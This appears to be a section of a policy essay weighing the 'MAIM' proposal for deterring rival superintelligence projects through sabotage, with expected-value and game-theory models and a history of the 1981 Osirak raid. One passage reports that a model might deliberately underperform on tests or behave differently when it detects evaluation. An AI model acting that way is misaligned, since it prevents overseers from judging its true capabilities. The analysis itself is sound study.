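The RAND critics feared that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and predicted a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Mazarr repeats the warning in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, where he doubts that intelligence on a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. He also argues that a country that reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes may be able to block the attack, so a threat to strike when a country gets close could encourage it to speed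 up. Knowing this, the rival would have reason to strike early, when its evidence is weakest.

*Against racing to AGI* describes a possible error in which a government wrongly concludes that a rival is training its most advanced system yet in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work. The government considers firing missiles at the building to keep its threats believable, but a strike would risk nuclear escalation.

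Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence makes conflict more likely, but they blame the AI race for this and say their proposal, MAIM, would reduce the problem through talks and verification. They are right that states would misread one another even without MAIM. Still, a government that has announced it will strike at a certain point has to consider its reputation when it receives a doubtful report, whereas one that has made no such announcement can wait for a better report.

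The plan for getting better evidence is also somewhat circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of attack would give states leverage to demand inspections instead of relying on spies. Abecassis objects that the threat carries little weight until the state making it can tell when its rival has crossed the line, and it needs the inspections to tell. The only solution he finds is to threaten things unrelated to dangerous AI until the rival admits inspectors, which he says is apparently unprecedented. He may be underestimating what spies could learn. If security at AI companies is as poor as Hendrycks and Khoja say, an intelligence service might learn enough to make an initial threat believable, though it would have to keep its source secret from the public it was trying to persuade.

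### Retaliation and attribution

Critics have examined at length the comparison with mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off that MAIM's name echoes. Wildeford and Delaney think MAD worked because a nuclear launch is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming and knows who fired, and enough of the victim's weapons will survive to hit back with devastating effect. They find few of these features in AI. A country moving gradually towards superintelligence never does anything as distinct as launching a missile. Advanced AI might imitate another country's methods well enough to hide who was behind an attack, and nobody knows whether the victim of an AI-enabled attack could respond.

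Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these are the wrong tests. Under MAD a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it disrupts a project that it considers an imminent threat. The state doesn't need to survive a first strike to do that, and nobody needs to know who did it, because the likelihood of sabotage is itself a reason not to start a project. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article adds that the two writers seem to have pictured AIs attacking one another, when MAIM is about states attacking AI projects.

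Wildeford and Delaney also ask how the victim of sabotage would retaliate. They cite the 2018 nuclear posture review, in which the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese government considering sabotage would have to weigh that threat, and might prefer to risk American dominance. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that a leading country could encourage this fear by committing to massive retaliation, while also hardening its projects and concealing its progress. They call the strategy risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. The commenter defending MAIM agrees that threatening all-out retaliation would be an attractive way to subvert it, though a destabilising one.

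Mazarr says that MAD kept the peace because neither superpower could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM makes the first strike the normal means of enforcement. Hendrycks and Khoja would not dispute this description, since they treat the parallel with MAD as a teaching aid.

### A line that may come too late

Deterrence requires some idea of what will provoke an attack. The MAIM paper's example is an intelligence recursion. In MIRI's critique, Abecassis argues that waiting for this means waiting until almost the last possible moment. Some people think a recursion could finish in days or weeks, too fast for a foreign government to notice it, agree on a response and carry it out. Even if it took longer, the step from AIs that write software, which everyone tolerates, to AIs that produce a decisive weapon might be short.

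He also expects salami slicing, in which a state approaches a forbidden act in steps so small that none seems worth a war. The share of AI research done by machines will probably rise smoothly. Developers themselves struggle to predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it considerably after the main training run with better tools and further training. A foreign government relying on spies would find all this even harder to judge.

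Hendrycks and Khoja answer the objection about timing by saying that most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. If the recursion proves faster, the inspections they propose could support an earlier line. In answer to the objection about precision, they think a deterrent can work without an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested that threshold by taking down the American power grid. Much of the law also works with deliberately loose words such as "reasonable". But they think some thresholds, such as "AGI", are too vague to give a rival useful information.

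The power grid is an imperfect comparison. If somebody blacks out half of America, both sides know it has happened and can argue about whether it was bad enough to deserve a response, but they may disagree about whether a recursion has happened at all. Delaney's example of Russian aircraft near NATO airspace is closer. Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot, but would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would shoot. This comparison is also imperfect, because radar shows where the aircraft was.

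Abecassis would move the line much further back, to the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Outsiders can see chip factories and data centres, and attacking them would stop more AI development. But countries would lose some benefits of advanced AI along with the danger, and a rival would have to threaten ordinary industrial investment that almost everyone now regards as legitimate. *Against racing to AGI* also questions how long such a line would hold. Algorithms and chips keep improving, and developers are learning to spread training over many sites, so at some point they will no longer need giant data centres to go beyond today's best systems.

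### When only missiles are left

The lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder depend on AI projects having poor security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that secure projects would leave only missiles as a threat, and the developments this would require are already plausible. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that a state-backed AI developer could use large numbers of AIs to find and fix flaws in its own software, while better surveillance made it harder to place a saboteur inside. Few cyberattacks have severely damaged a chosen target, even in wars between countries with strong cyber forces. With better security, the ladder would have little between espionage, if that still worked, and air strikes near the top.

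The paper's answer is for states to refrain from excessive hardening. According to Delaney, someone who prefers MAIM to an American race might therefore want the United States not to pursue the highest of five commonly used levels of AI security, which is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. The United States would accept more foreign spying so that its rivals did not have to resort to bombing.

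It would be hard for companies to stay open to sabotage for long. A company that leaves its systems open to a foreign intelligence service also makes them easier for others to break into, and *Superintelligence Strategy* itself argues for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. Companies also have commercial secrets to protect. And after a first attempt at sabotage, the victim's politicians would demand better security whatever the theory recommended. A small attack that fails could therefore leave the attacker without the milder options next time.

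### Message or provocation

Most of these disputes depend on how the victim would interpret a limited attack. Hendrycks and Khoja treat such an attack partly as communication. If talks have failed to establish what a state will not tolerate, early escalation can show a rival that it has crossed a line. Delaney lists the same point in MAIM's favour. He thinks China would probably begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time for a settlement before open war. Starting this way might also make China's threats more believable, since it has issued many "final warnings" over the years that came to little.

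Critics warn that an attack may anger a rival without stopping its project. Abecassis describes the developers restoring an earlier copy of the model and continuing, now with a reason to guard it better. Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it is the bid for total dominance that is unilateral and coercive, and that a state resisting it acts in self-defence. Wildeford and Delaney observe that most people regard training an AI as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to change as the stakes become clear, and note that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but the victim of an attack next year would judge it by the opinions held at the time.

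The two sides are partly describing different attacks. A limited attack is most likely to work as a warning if the victim knows who carried it out, what activity prompted it and what would end it, and if the attacker is visibly restraining itself. By contrast, Delaney expects the United States would escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own.

Covert sabotage meets few of these conditions. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that an anonymous attack can still disrupt a project and discourage others. But if the victim doesn't know who attacked, or mistakes the damage for a software fault, it learns nothing about anyone's red lines. An attacker can reveal itself privately, but then the victim knows whom to retaliate against. An attack under MAIM can therefore seldom be deniable and also send a clear message.

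Sabotage may also do harm that a project's owners can't easily measure. Delaney suggests that China might tamper with American models, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the United States unable to trust them for military use. This would be useful to China even if the attack destroyed nothing. But a government in a hurry might deploy the suspect models anyway and risk losing control of AI.

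### Can outsiders still see a recursion?

In a post quoted in MIRI's critique, Hendrycks predicted that outsiders would be able to detect and disrupt a recursion. He and Khoja distinguish a recursion from the AI-assisted research of 2025. By October 2026, Rendall and colleagues thought that the early stages of AI improving AI had arguably begun, because coding agents played a crucial role in AI engineering. A foreign government would have to judge how far that role fell short of full autonomy, and how much of the work people would have to hand over to AI before the government would attack.

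Some signs might be visible from outside. Barnett and Scher suggest checking whether leading researchers have stopped publishing or disappeared from public view. They also ask whether monitoring the power grid near a data centre could reveal a training run, but leave the question open. Even if monitoring could reveal one, electricity use would not show whether people or AIs were directing the research.

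A government could also get hold of a rival's model, perhaps by spying, and test it. Barnett and Scher warn that the developer might have locked the model's best abilities behind a password, or that the model might underperform on purpose. Rendall and colleagues add that frontier systems can often detect that they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently as a result. A poor score would therefore be weak evidence that the model couldn't do AI research. Even if a good score showed that it could, the government still wouldn't know whether the model's owners had set thousands of copies to work autonomously.

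Mazarr doubts that there will be a single moment to detect. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence to emerge from a thousand small steps, at different times in different fields. He finds this reassuring because leaders who see no sudden threshold will be less tempted to attack. Delaney's review includes the counterargument that a rise lasting months to years would give China time to notice the trend. A government that notices the trend must still decide when to act. Good spying might be enough for it to decide in secret, but its allies and the public would have only its word that a recursion had begun.

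## When an uncertain attack looks worth making

A government that fears a rival's AI project has to decide whether to attack before it knows how well the attack will work. One way to decide is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Nobody has reliable numbers for an attack on an AI project, so the ones below are only illustrative, but they help show which disagreements would change the decision.

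### A worked example

Suppose that, to the attacker, doing nothing is worth 0, delaying the rival is worth 20, and stopping the rival for good is worth 100. If the rival's project survives the attack, the rival retaliates or the conflict widens in some other way, and this escalation is worth −60. A partly successful attack brings both the delay and the escalation, so it is worth 20 − 60 = −40. An attack that fails outright brings only the escalation and is worth −60.

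| Outcome | Value | Chance with good intelligence | Chance with poor intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full success | +100 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Partial success | −40 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Failure | −60 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Expected value of attacking | | +28 | −16 |

With good intelligence about the rival's sites, attacking is worth (0.5 × 100) − (0.4 × 40) − (0.1 × 60) = 28, which is better than doing nothing. With poor intelligence, it is worth (0.2 × 100) − (0.6 × 40) − (0.2 × 60) = −16. The rival's project survives 50% of the time when the intelligence is good and 80% of the time when it is poor. The two attacks might still sound alike in a briefing, because the chance of setting the rival back at least somewhat is 90% with good intelligence and 80% with poor intelligence.

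The attack with poor intelligence would break even if the harm from escalation were 40 instead of 60, if a delay were worth about 47, or if stopping the rival were worth 180. Two governments with the same intelligence could therefore reach opposite decisions if one is more afraid of the rival or expects a milder response.

The case for partial sabotage assumes that delaying a rival is valuable and that escalation would do little harm. Suppose the expected harm from escalation after a small cyberattack is only 10, whether or not the attack works, and a delay is worth 20. An attack that only delays the rival is then worth +10, and one that fails is worth −10. Even with no chance of stopping the rival, an attack with a 70% chance of causing a delay and a 30% chance of failing would be worth +4 on average. However, it is doubtful that the harm from escalation would stay at 10.

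The example favors the attacker by assuming that full success brings no retaliation. That might be true of a pivotal act that left its owner in control of everything, but a country that has lost its AI project to a maiming attack still has armed forces to retaliate with. If escalation subtracts 60 even after a complete success, the expected value of the attack with good intelligence falls from +28 to −2.

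A single figure for escalation also doesn't show what kind of harm to expect. An average of 60 could come from nearly certain sanctions and cyberattacks or from a small chance of nuclear war, and many leaders would refuse to treat those as equivalent.

### Striking again

An attacker can raise the overall chance of success by trying again after a failure, but a failed attack warns the victim, who can then hide or disperse the project, as Iraq did with its nuclear programme after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981. If each attempt had a 50% chance and a failure changed nothing, two attempts would succeed 75% of the time. If the victim's response cuts the second attempt's chance to 20%, the overall chance is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.2) = 60%, so the second attempt adds 10 percentage points instead of 25.

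A second attempt may not be worth making after the first fails. Suppose a success gains 100, each failure loses 60, and the chance of success falls from 50% on the first attempt to 20% on the second. Ignoring partial results, the first attempt has an expected value of (0.5 × 100) − (0.5 × 60) = +20, and the second has an expected value of (0.2 × 100) − (0.8 × 60) = −28. An attacker who planned to keep striking until something worked might reasonably stop after one failure.

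The result is different if the first failure has already provoked all the retaliation the victim can manage. A second attempt then provokes no more and is worth +20, so the attacker has reason to continue. This could turn a failed strike on a weak country into a long campaign, whereas a nuclear-armed country can always escalate further.

An attacker can also learn from a failure. The victim might move equipment in view of satellites, or repair a site whose importance the attacker had not recognised. If the first attempt had a 50% chance of success and this information raised the second's to 60%, at least one of the two would succeed 80% of the time. Whether a failed attack makes the next one more likely to succeed therefore depends on which side learns more from it, and the victim has the advantage of knowing where its own sites are.

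### Why a rising state cannot promise restraint

So far the example has taken the rival's rise as given. In principle the two countries could make a deal instead, since fighting destroys things that both want. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post, gives the example of Strongland, which has an 80% chance of beating Weakville in a war. Both would do better to divide whatever is in dispute roughly 80 to 20 than to fight over it.

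The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave two main reasons why rational governments may fail to make such a deal. First, each knows things about its own strength and resolve that it has reason to hide or exaggerate. Second, they may face a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer some agreement to war but at least one will later have a reason to break it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both reasons to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war, mostly because of the commitment problem.

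In Fearon's model of preventive war, one state is about to grow stronger and the other knows it. The rising state would like to promise not to use its new strength to demand more, but no court or police force can hold it to that promise. The declining state therefore compares fighting now with accepting whatever terms its rival will later impose. If the expected decline is large enough relative to the harm it would suffer in a war, it attacks.

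Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works through a version with a simple result. Let d be the share of the disputed goods that a war would destroy, and let Δ be the rise in the growing state's chance of winning. If the rise comes in one step and both states care mainly about the long run, the declining state prefers to attack when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

The left side is what it gains by fighting now instead of later, and the right side is what the war destroys. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, attacking is rational when the rise is more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half or more, no rise is large enough to make attacking rational.

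The risk of attack depends on how fast power shifts as well as how far. A rising state that is still weak can try to avert an attack by making concessions to its rival. If it rises slowly, it can make many concessions, and they add up. But if it will become dominant within a year, even conceding everything in dispute for that year may not make up for what the rival loses afterwards. An intelligence recursion would produce this kind of large, fast shift. Levy, a political scientist who studies preventive war, argues that even a small shift can provoke an attack if it crosses an important military threshold. His clearest example is the acquisition of nuclear weapons.

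The declining state in Fearon's model fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. Neither side is greedy or mistaken about the other's motives. In 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's growing military power. Even if a stronger Russia never attacked, it could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans and endangered Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. A Russian promise to hold back would have been so plainly unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

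He describes a possible solution, in which the rising state gives away some of the sources of its strength. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let others make compensating gains. The AI equivalent might be sharing chips or models, or accepting a limit on computing power. Such a concession could benefit the rising state, which might otherwise be attacked.

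Fearon's and Powell's models leave out partly successful attacks because they treat war as a lottery in which one state wins everything and keeps it. This makes sabotage that does little damage look better than it is. Under the inequality, an operation that destroyed only 5% of what was at stake would be justified against a rise of little more than 5 percentage points, but only if it settled the contest for good. If the sabotage gains only eight months, the two states then face the same commitment problem again, and their promises are harder to believe.

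Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that the rising state in these models has an interest in peace, because peace lets it keep growing. The victim of a failed attack might therefore prefer to harden its project and work faster, and delay any retaliation until it is stronger. Monteiro and Debs also give reason to doubt this, since Germany and Japan were weak but rising before the Second World War and went to war anyway.

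### Doubt about the rival's progress

An attack on a project that would never have produced a decisive advantage gains nothing and still risks escalation. Suppose the attacker in the worked example thinks the rival's project has only an even chance of succeeding if left alone. Stopping it is then worth 50 instead of 100, and delaying it is worth 10. The value of the attack with good intelligence falls from +28 to −1.

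A government in doubt therefore has reason to wait, as long as it can get better evidence before the chance to attack disappears. If it believes the rival could go from an uncertain lead to an unbeatable one in a few weeks, it may decide that the evidence won't arrive in time. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or it might discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

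Governments also can't easily clear up each other's doubts by talking. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, so they offered no real concessions. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about 50% if it attacked at once. Japan knew much more about Russian forces in the region than Russia knew about Japan's, but telling Russia how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. A state with hidden access to a rival's data centres has the same difficulty.

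After an attack that partly succeeds, the attacker also needs to know how much damage it did. The victim has reason to mislead the attacker, either by exaggerating its recovery to discourage another strike or by pretending the damage was severe so that it can work undisturbed.

### How likely is a preventive attack?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply this theory to AGI. RAND later published a version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They use four variables:

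- the characteristics of the expected shift in the balance of power
- how effective the available preventive strategies would be
- how much those strategies would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including a future in which the rival makes excessive demands once it is stronger

These factors correspond fairly closely to the numbers in the worked example. The expected shift and the belief in inevitable conflict determine how much stopping the rival is worth. Effectiveness determines the chances of full success, partial success and failure. Escalation is one of the costs. Because effectiveness comes in degrees, the framework allows for a partly successful attack, while Fearon's and Powell's models do not.

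Burdette and Demelash consider three scenarios and judge war unlikely in absolute terms. They also conclude that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. MAIM's supporters usually describe almost the reverse, in which a country that is behind sabotages the leader. An attack to preserve a monopoly looks more like a pivotal act. One plausible reason for the difference in likelihood is that a state that already has AGI would have better tools for an attack and less to fear from a weaker rival's response.

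Burdette and Demelash think the odds of attack are highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a durable lead for whoever gets there first. Slow diffusion of AI through the economy and the armed forces would lower the odds, because a country that was behind would think it had time to catch up. They write that leaders "might roll the iron dice" if they expected an irrevocable shift that would leave them at the mercy of enemies and thought they could use force without starting a general war.

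Clark (2025), in issue 430 of the AI newsletter *Import AI*, concludes that persuading governments to take powerful AI seriously may make them more willing to attack. Clark doesn't think this settles whether to inform them. Leaders who understood the danger of losing control of AI might also become more interested in a joint halt, and uninformed leaders could panic when they found out.

Burdette and Demelash also suggest making attacks harder by building dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that AGI development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against much of this, as explained above. In the worked example, finished hardening could turn an attack worth +28 into one worth −16, and a rational rival would then leave the project alone. But the rival can see the construction, and while it is under way, the rival can still make the attack worth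 +28 but will soon lose the chance. Powell argues that large, rapid shifts like this are dangerous. Hardening is safer if it happens early, before anyone is frightened enough to attack.

### Two game models of the race

Another set of models covers why countries race and leaves out the attack. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose either a baseline pace or a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives a benefit A, and the other receives a smaller benefit B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

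Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline. A country that does the same can expect 0.5A + 0.5B. If it accelerates, it can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting the first from the second shows that accelerating pays when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If one country accelerates, both incur c whatever the other does, so the other is always better off accelerating too. So when the inequality holds, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off if neither did.

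For example, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.3. The left side is 0.2 × 80 = 16. If c is 10, a country gets 60 when both hold back but 66 if it alone accelerates. Both therefore accelerate, and each gets 50. If c is 30, a country that accelerates alone gets only 46, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country gets only 14 if it holds back while its rival accelerates, against 30 if both accelerate. Abraham and colleagues call this second case a coordination game.

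With these numbers, a country in the coordination game should hold back only if it is more than 53% sure that the other will (16 divided by 30). The model doesn't include attacks, but it suggests how a failed one could speed up a race. A country that was 60% sure that its rival would hold back would hold back too. If it then found the rival's malware in its data centres and its confidence fell to 40%, it would accelerate, even though neither country's technology or interests had changed.

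Abraham and colleagues also consider a race over many rounds, in which AGI has some chance of arriving each round and ordinary AI progress brings smaller rewards in the meantime. If restraint earns better interim rewards than racing, countries can maintain restraint more easily when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, because those rewards then make up more of the total. This gives some support to partial sabotage, since a delay that made AGI less likely in each round could help countries escape a prisoner's dilemma, as long as the attack did not destroy the trust this requires.

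The model rests on strong assumptions, many of which Abraham and colleagues list. Under the model, both countries see the same risks and rewards, AGI is certain to arrive, and coming second has no special advantages. Companies are not included as separate players. The inequality helps identify what a policy would have to change, but nobody can measure A, B or c well enough to say which game the United States and China are playing.

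In the simplest game in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the United States and China would achieve the most economic growth by cooperating, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. This is much worse than the outcome MAIM's supporters hope for, in which the threat of sabotage makes most actual sabotage unnecessary.

Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might follow from an AGI breakthrough, repeated interaction between the two countries, and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Each addition makes the competition less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model also includes growing dangers that both countries share, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of AGI to others. In summarizing the models, Root mentions sabotage and strikes but no outcome between success and failure. If a strike can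 only succeed or fail in the model, gaining a useful year may count the same as gaining a month and an enraged rival.

Repeated interaction between rivals can support restraint in Abraham and colleagues' model, where a country that accelerates now may lose the other's cooperation later. In Root's model, repetition makes matters worse. These results depend on which moves each model allows, so neither can be assumed to hold for rivals in general.

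### Fear of a decisive advantage

In most of these arguments, the attacker acts because it expects AI to give a rival overwhelming power. Fearon doubts that AI will do this. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI would not allow a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defence against its missiles. Nobody could test such a plan realistically, and the defender could use decoys, unpredictable movements and other ways of delivering its weapons. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* similarly argues that AGI would face many of the obstacles that already make decisive victories rare in conventional war. If policymakers agree, preventive conflict over AGI should be unlikely.

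In another chapter of the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. Fear of a disarming strike could lead a government to attack even if such a strike were impossible. Sarah Kreps therefore thinks the most dangerous time is a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when rivals can only guess at each other's abilities, and suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes developers careless. A country that has just suffered a partial attack would probably work faster and more secretly, which would be bad by either argument.

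Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* what the United States could do to reduce this fear. They think it is far from clear that a decisive advantage is possible, but they worry that adversaries might risk nuclear war to prevent one that threatened their survival. Ordinary ways of making a promise believable may not work. For example, a government can stake its reputation on a promise, but an aggressive government might give up its reputation for permanent dominance. A government's intentions could also change. Even a sincere American president could not guarantee how a successor would use superintelligence, and great power might change the president's own intentions.

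They are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which a rival is unsure of several things at once. China might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to destroy other states. If a Chinese planner thought the first was 50 percent likely, and each of the others 50 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be one in eight. American reassurance would then only have to keep China's fear below the level at which it would attack, and perhaps only until China caught up. If China discovered an act of American sabotage, much of that reassurance would be undone, because the sabotage would be direct evidence about how the United States would use a decisive advantage.

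Rendall and colleagues discuss the fear of a decisive advantage as part of a larger argument against racing. The three risks in their title are that a rival wins the race, that the race causes a war, and that humanity loses control of AI. Because AI capabilities are hard to measure, two governments may assess the same systems so differently that both expect to win a war. Covert cyberattacks could make this worse, because a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already compromised its systems. So after an intrusion that the attacker considers a modest success, the victim might stand firm when it would have backed down had it known.

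They also accept, citing Fearon's arguments, that fears of a disarming strike might be unjustified, but expect that such fears could still make governments quick to use force in a crisis. A weaker state that was losing ground might automate part of its decision to launch nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union did with its "dead hand" system. An attacker would then have less reason to assume that people would have time to recognize that a limited strike was limited.

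Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, and they urge the United States not to provoke it into doing so. In terms of the worked example, stopping a rival that is not racing gains less, while the escalation could do just as much harm. A failed attack might also persuade that rival to start racing.

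## What followed earlier attacks on nuclear programmes

Nobody is known to have wrecked a rival's bid for superintelligence, so people who argue about maiming attacks often draw on nuclear history. States attacked nuclear facilities at least 16 times between 1942 and 2007. Several scholars think one of these attacks, Israel's 1981 bombing of the Osirak reactor, turned Iraq from a hesitant rival into a determined one. The worry is that an attack on China could do the same.

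### Three attacks on one reactor

Iraq first asked France for a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. France instead agreed in 1975 to sell Iraq a research reactor, Osirak, which was much less suited to making plutonium. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, said publicly that the purchase was a step towards an Arab atomic bomb, as the political scientist Dan Reiter recounts in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005).

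Israel first tried to stop Iraq's reactor project in spring 1979, when its agents bombed the reactor core in the French port where it awaited shipment. According to Fields, in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, they damaged the core but did not destroy it, and France and Iraq continued the project. Iranian jets struck the reactor site in September 1980, at the start of the Iran–Iraq war, but hit only secondary buildings. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s bombed the unfinished reactor in less than two minutes, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

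The sabotage in France and the Iranian air strike had done little damage to Iraq's nuclear programme and had given Iraq plenty of warning. By 1981 Iraq had surrounded the site with earth banks and camouflage netting and put its air defences on high alert, but these measures did not save the reactor.

In *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), the CIA reported that the raid had wrecked the reactor's containment vessel and control room but had done little or no damage to many components below ground. It thought France could rebuild the reactor in one to three years. France never did, although Saudi Arabia agreed to help pay. Much of the delay on the plutonium route therefore depended on a French decision that Israel did not control.

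Iraq did not strike back at the time. It was fighting Iran, did not border Israel and had no missiles that could reach it.

### The secret programme

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) draws on new Iraqi sources and finds that the Osirak raid had mixed effects. The raid set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but it forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build nuclear weapons.

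Fields quotes her as describing Iraq's efforts before the raid as "both directionless and disorganized." Ynet reported that Imad Khadduri, one of the scientists involved, told the BBC they had been "only dabbling" in calculations until the attack, after which money poured in.

Saddam wanted a bomb before the 1981 raid. *The Israel Factor and the Iraqi Nuclear Program* (Brands, 2011) describes a private meeting in March 1979 at which he talked of getting a nuclear weapon from the Soviet Union so that Iraq could fight a long conventional war against Israel without fear of nuclear retaliation. One of his scientists later said that in December 1979 Saddam had ordered them to build a weapon. But Saddam also kept his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, in prison from 1979, which is hard to reconcile with an urgent programme. Three months after the raid, he brought Jafar back and told him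 that Iraq would now secretly build a bomb to deter Israel.

Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. He took these figures from Jafar and another Iraqi scientist, Khidhir Hamza. Several people who knew the programme accused Hamza of exaggerating, but the later figures have some independent support. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* cites 1991 testimony by the weapons inspector David Kay, who put the nuclear workforce at about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. Investigators first valued the programme at about $5 billion and later doubled that estimate. The starting figures, and therefore the rate of growth, are less certain, but the programme clearly became much larger.

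Iraq's programme also became harder to detect. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons, by arguing that leaving would reveal Iraq's intentions. "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them," he said. International inspectors could then confirm that the reactor was in ruins while the real work went on elsewhere. Reiter adds that the Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their plants, and to build walls that would blow away in a blast, leaving the frame standing for quick repair.

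American officials were partly fooled. Within ten weeks of the raid, the State Department's intelligence branch had judged that the setback was temporary and that the raid might have increased Iraq's interest in nuclear weapons, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021). But in June 1983, nearly two years after Saddam gave Jafar his orders, the CIA still saw no identifiable weapons programme. There may have been little to see yet, since the official American investigation of Iraq's weapons, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005), dates the more secretive enrichment effort to the mid-1980s. Even so, inspectors were shocked by the size of what they found after the 1991 Gulf War.

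### Did the raid buy useful time?

Defenders of the raid mainly point out that Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, or when an American-led coalition drove it out the next year. According to Israel National News, the Israeli analyst Ephraim Kam thinks that without the raid Iraq would probably have had a weapon before the invasion, and that the United States would then have been unlikely to fight.

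Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's case for this reading the best one. Tamsett argued that losing Osirak forced Iraq to give up on plutonium and enrich uranium instead, which meant solving new engineering problems and finding new suppliers. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that this route was slower.

Reiter doubts that Osirak would have produced a bomb in time anyway. Estimates of its plutonium output ranged from about 1 kilogram a year (CIA) to 8 (Israel), and even the most sophisticated bomb design needs about 5. To divert enough for one bomb, the Iraqis would have had to move highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times, with French technicians on site every day. If France had noticed, it could have stopped supplying fuel. And by 1991 Iraqi scientists had still not worked out how to build the bomb itself, a problem they would have faced with any material.

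Reiter's argument is persuasive about the early 1980s but less so about later years. Iraq had agreed to admit the French technicians only until 1989, and the argument relies on France staying firm with a customer that also sold it oil.

The raid led Iraq to replace a slow route to a bomb, which was under inspection, with a secret programme that was difficult but uninspected. The secret programme might have produced far more bomb material than Osirak. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge (a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it) and plans for a thousand. Jafar expected enough material for a first bomb by 1993 or 1994. The former inspector David Albright estimated that Iraq could have had enough for two bombs by 1995 and for three more each year from 1997.

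The Gulf War, which Saddam Hussein provoked by invading Kuwait, ended Iraq's nuclear programme. If he had waited five years to invade, people might now remember Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor as the event that led Iraq to build the bomb. If the raid did delay the programme, the delay was useful because of the war, which the Israeli planners could not have foreseen.

### Stuxnet

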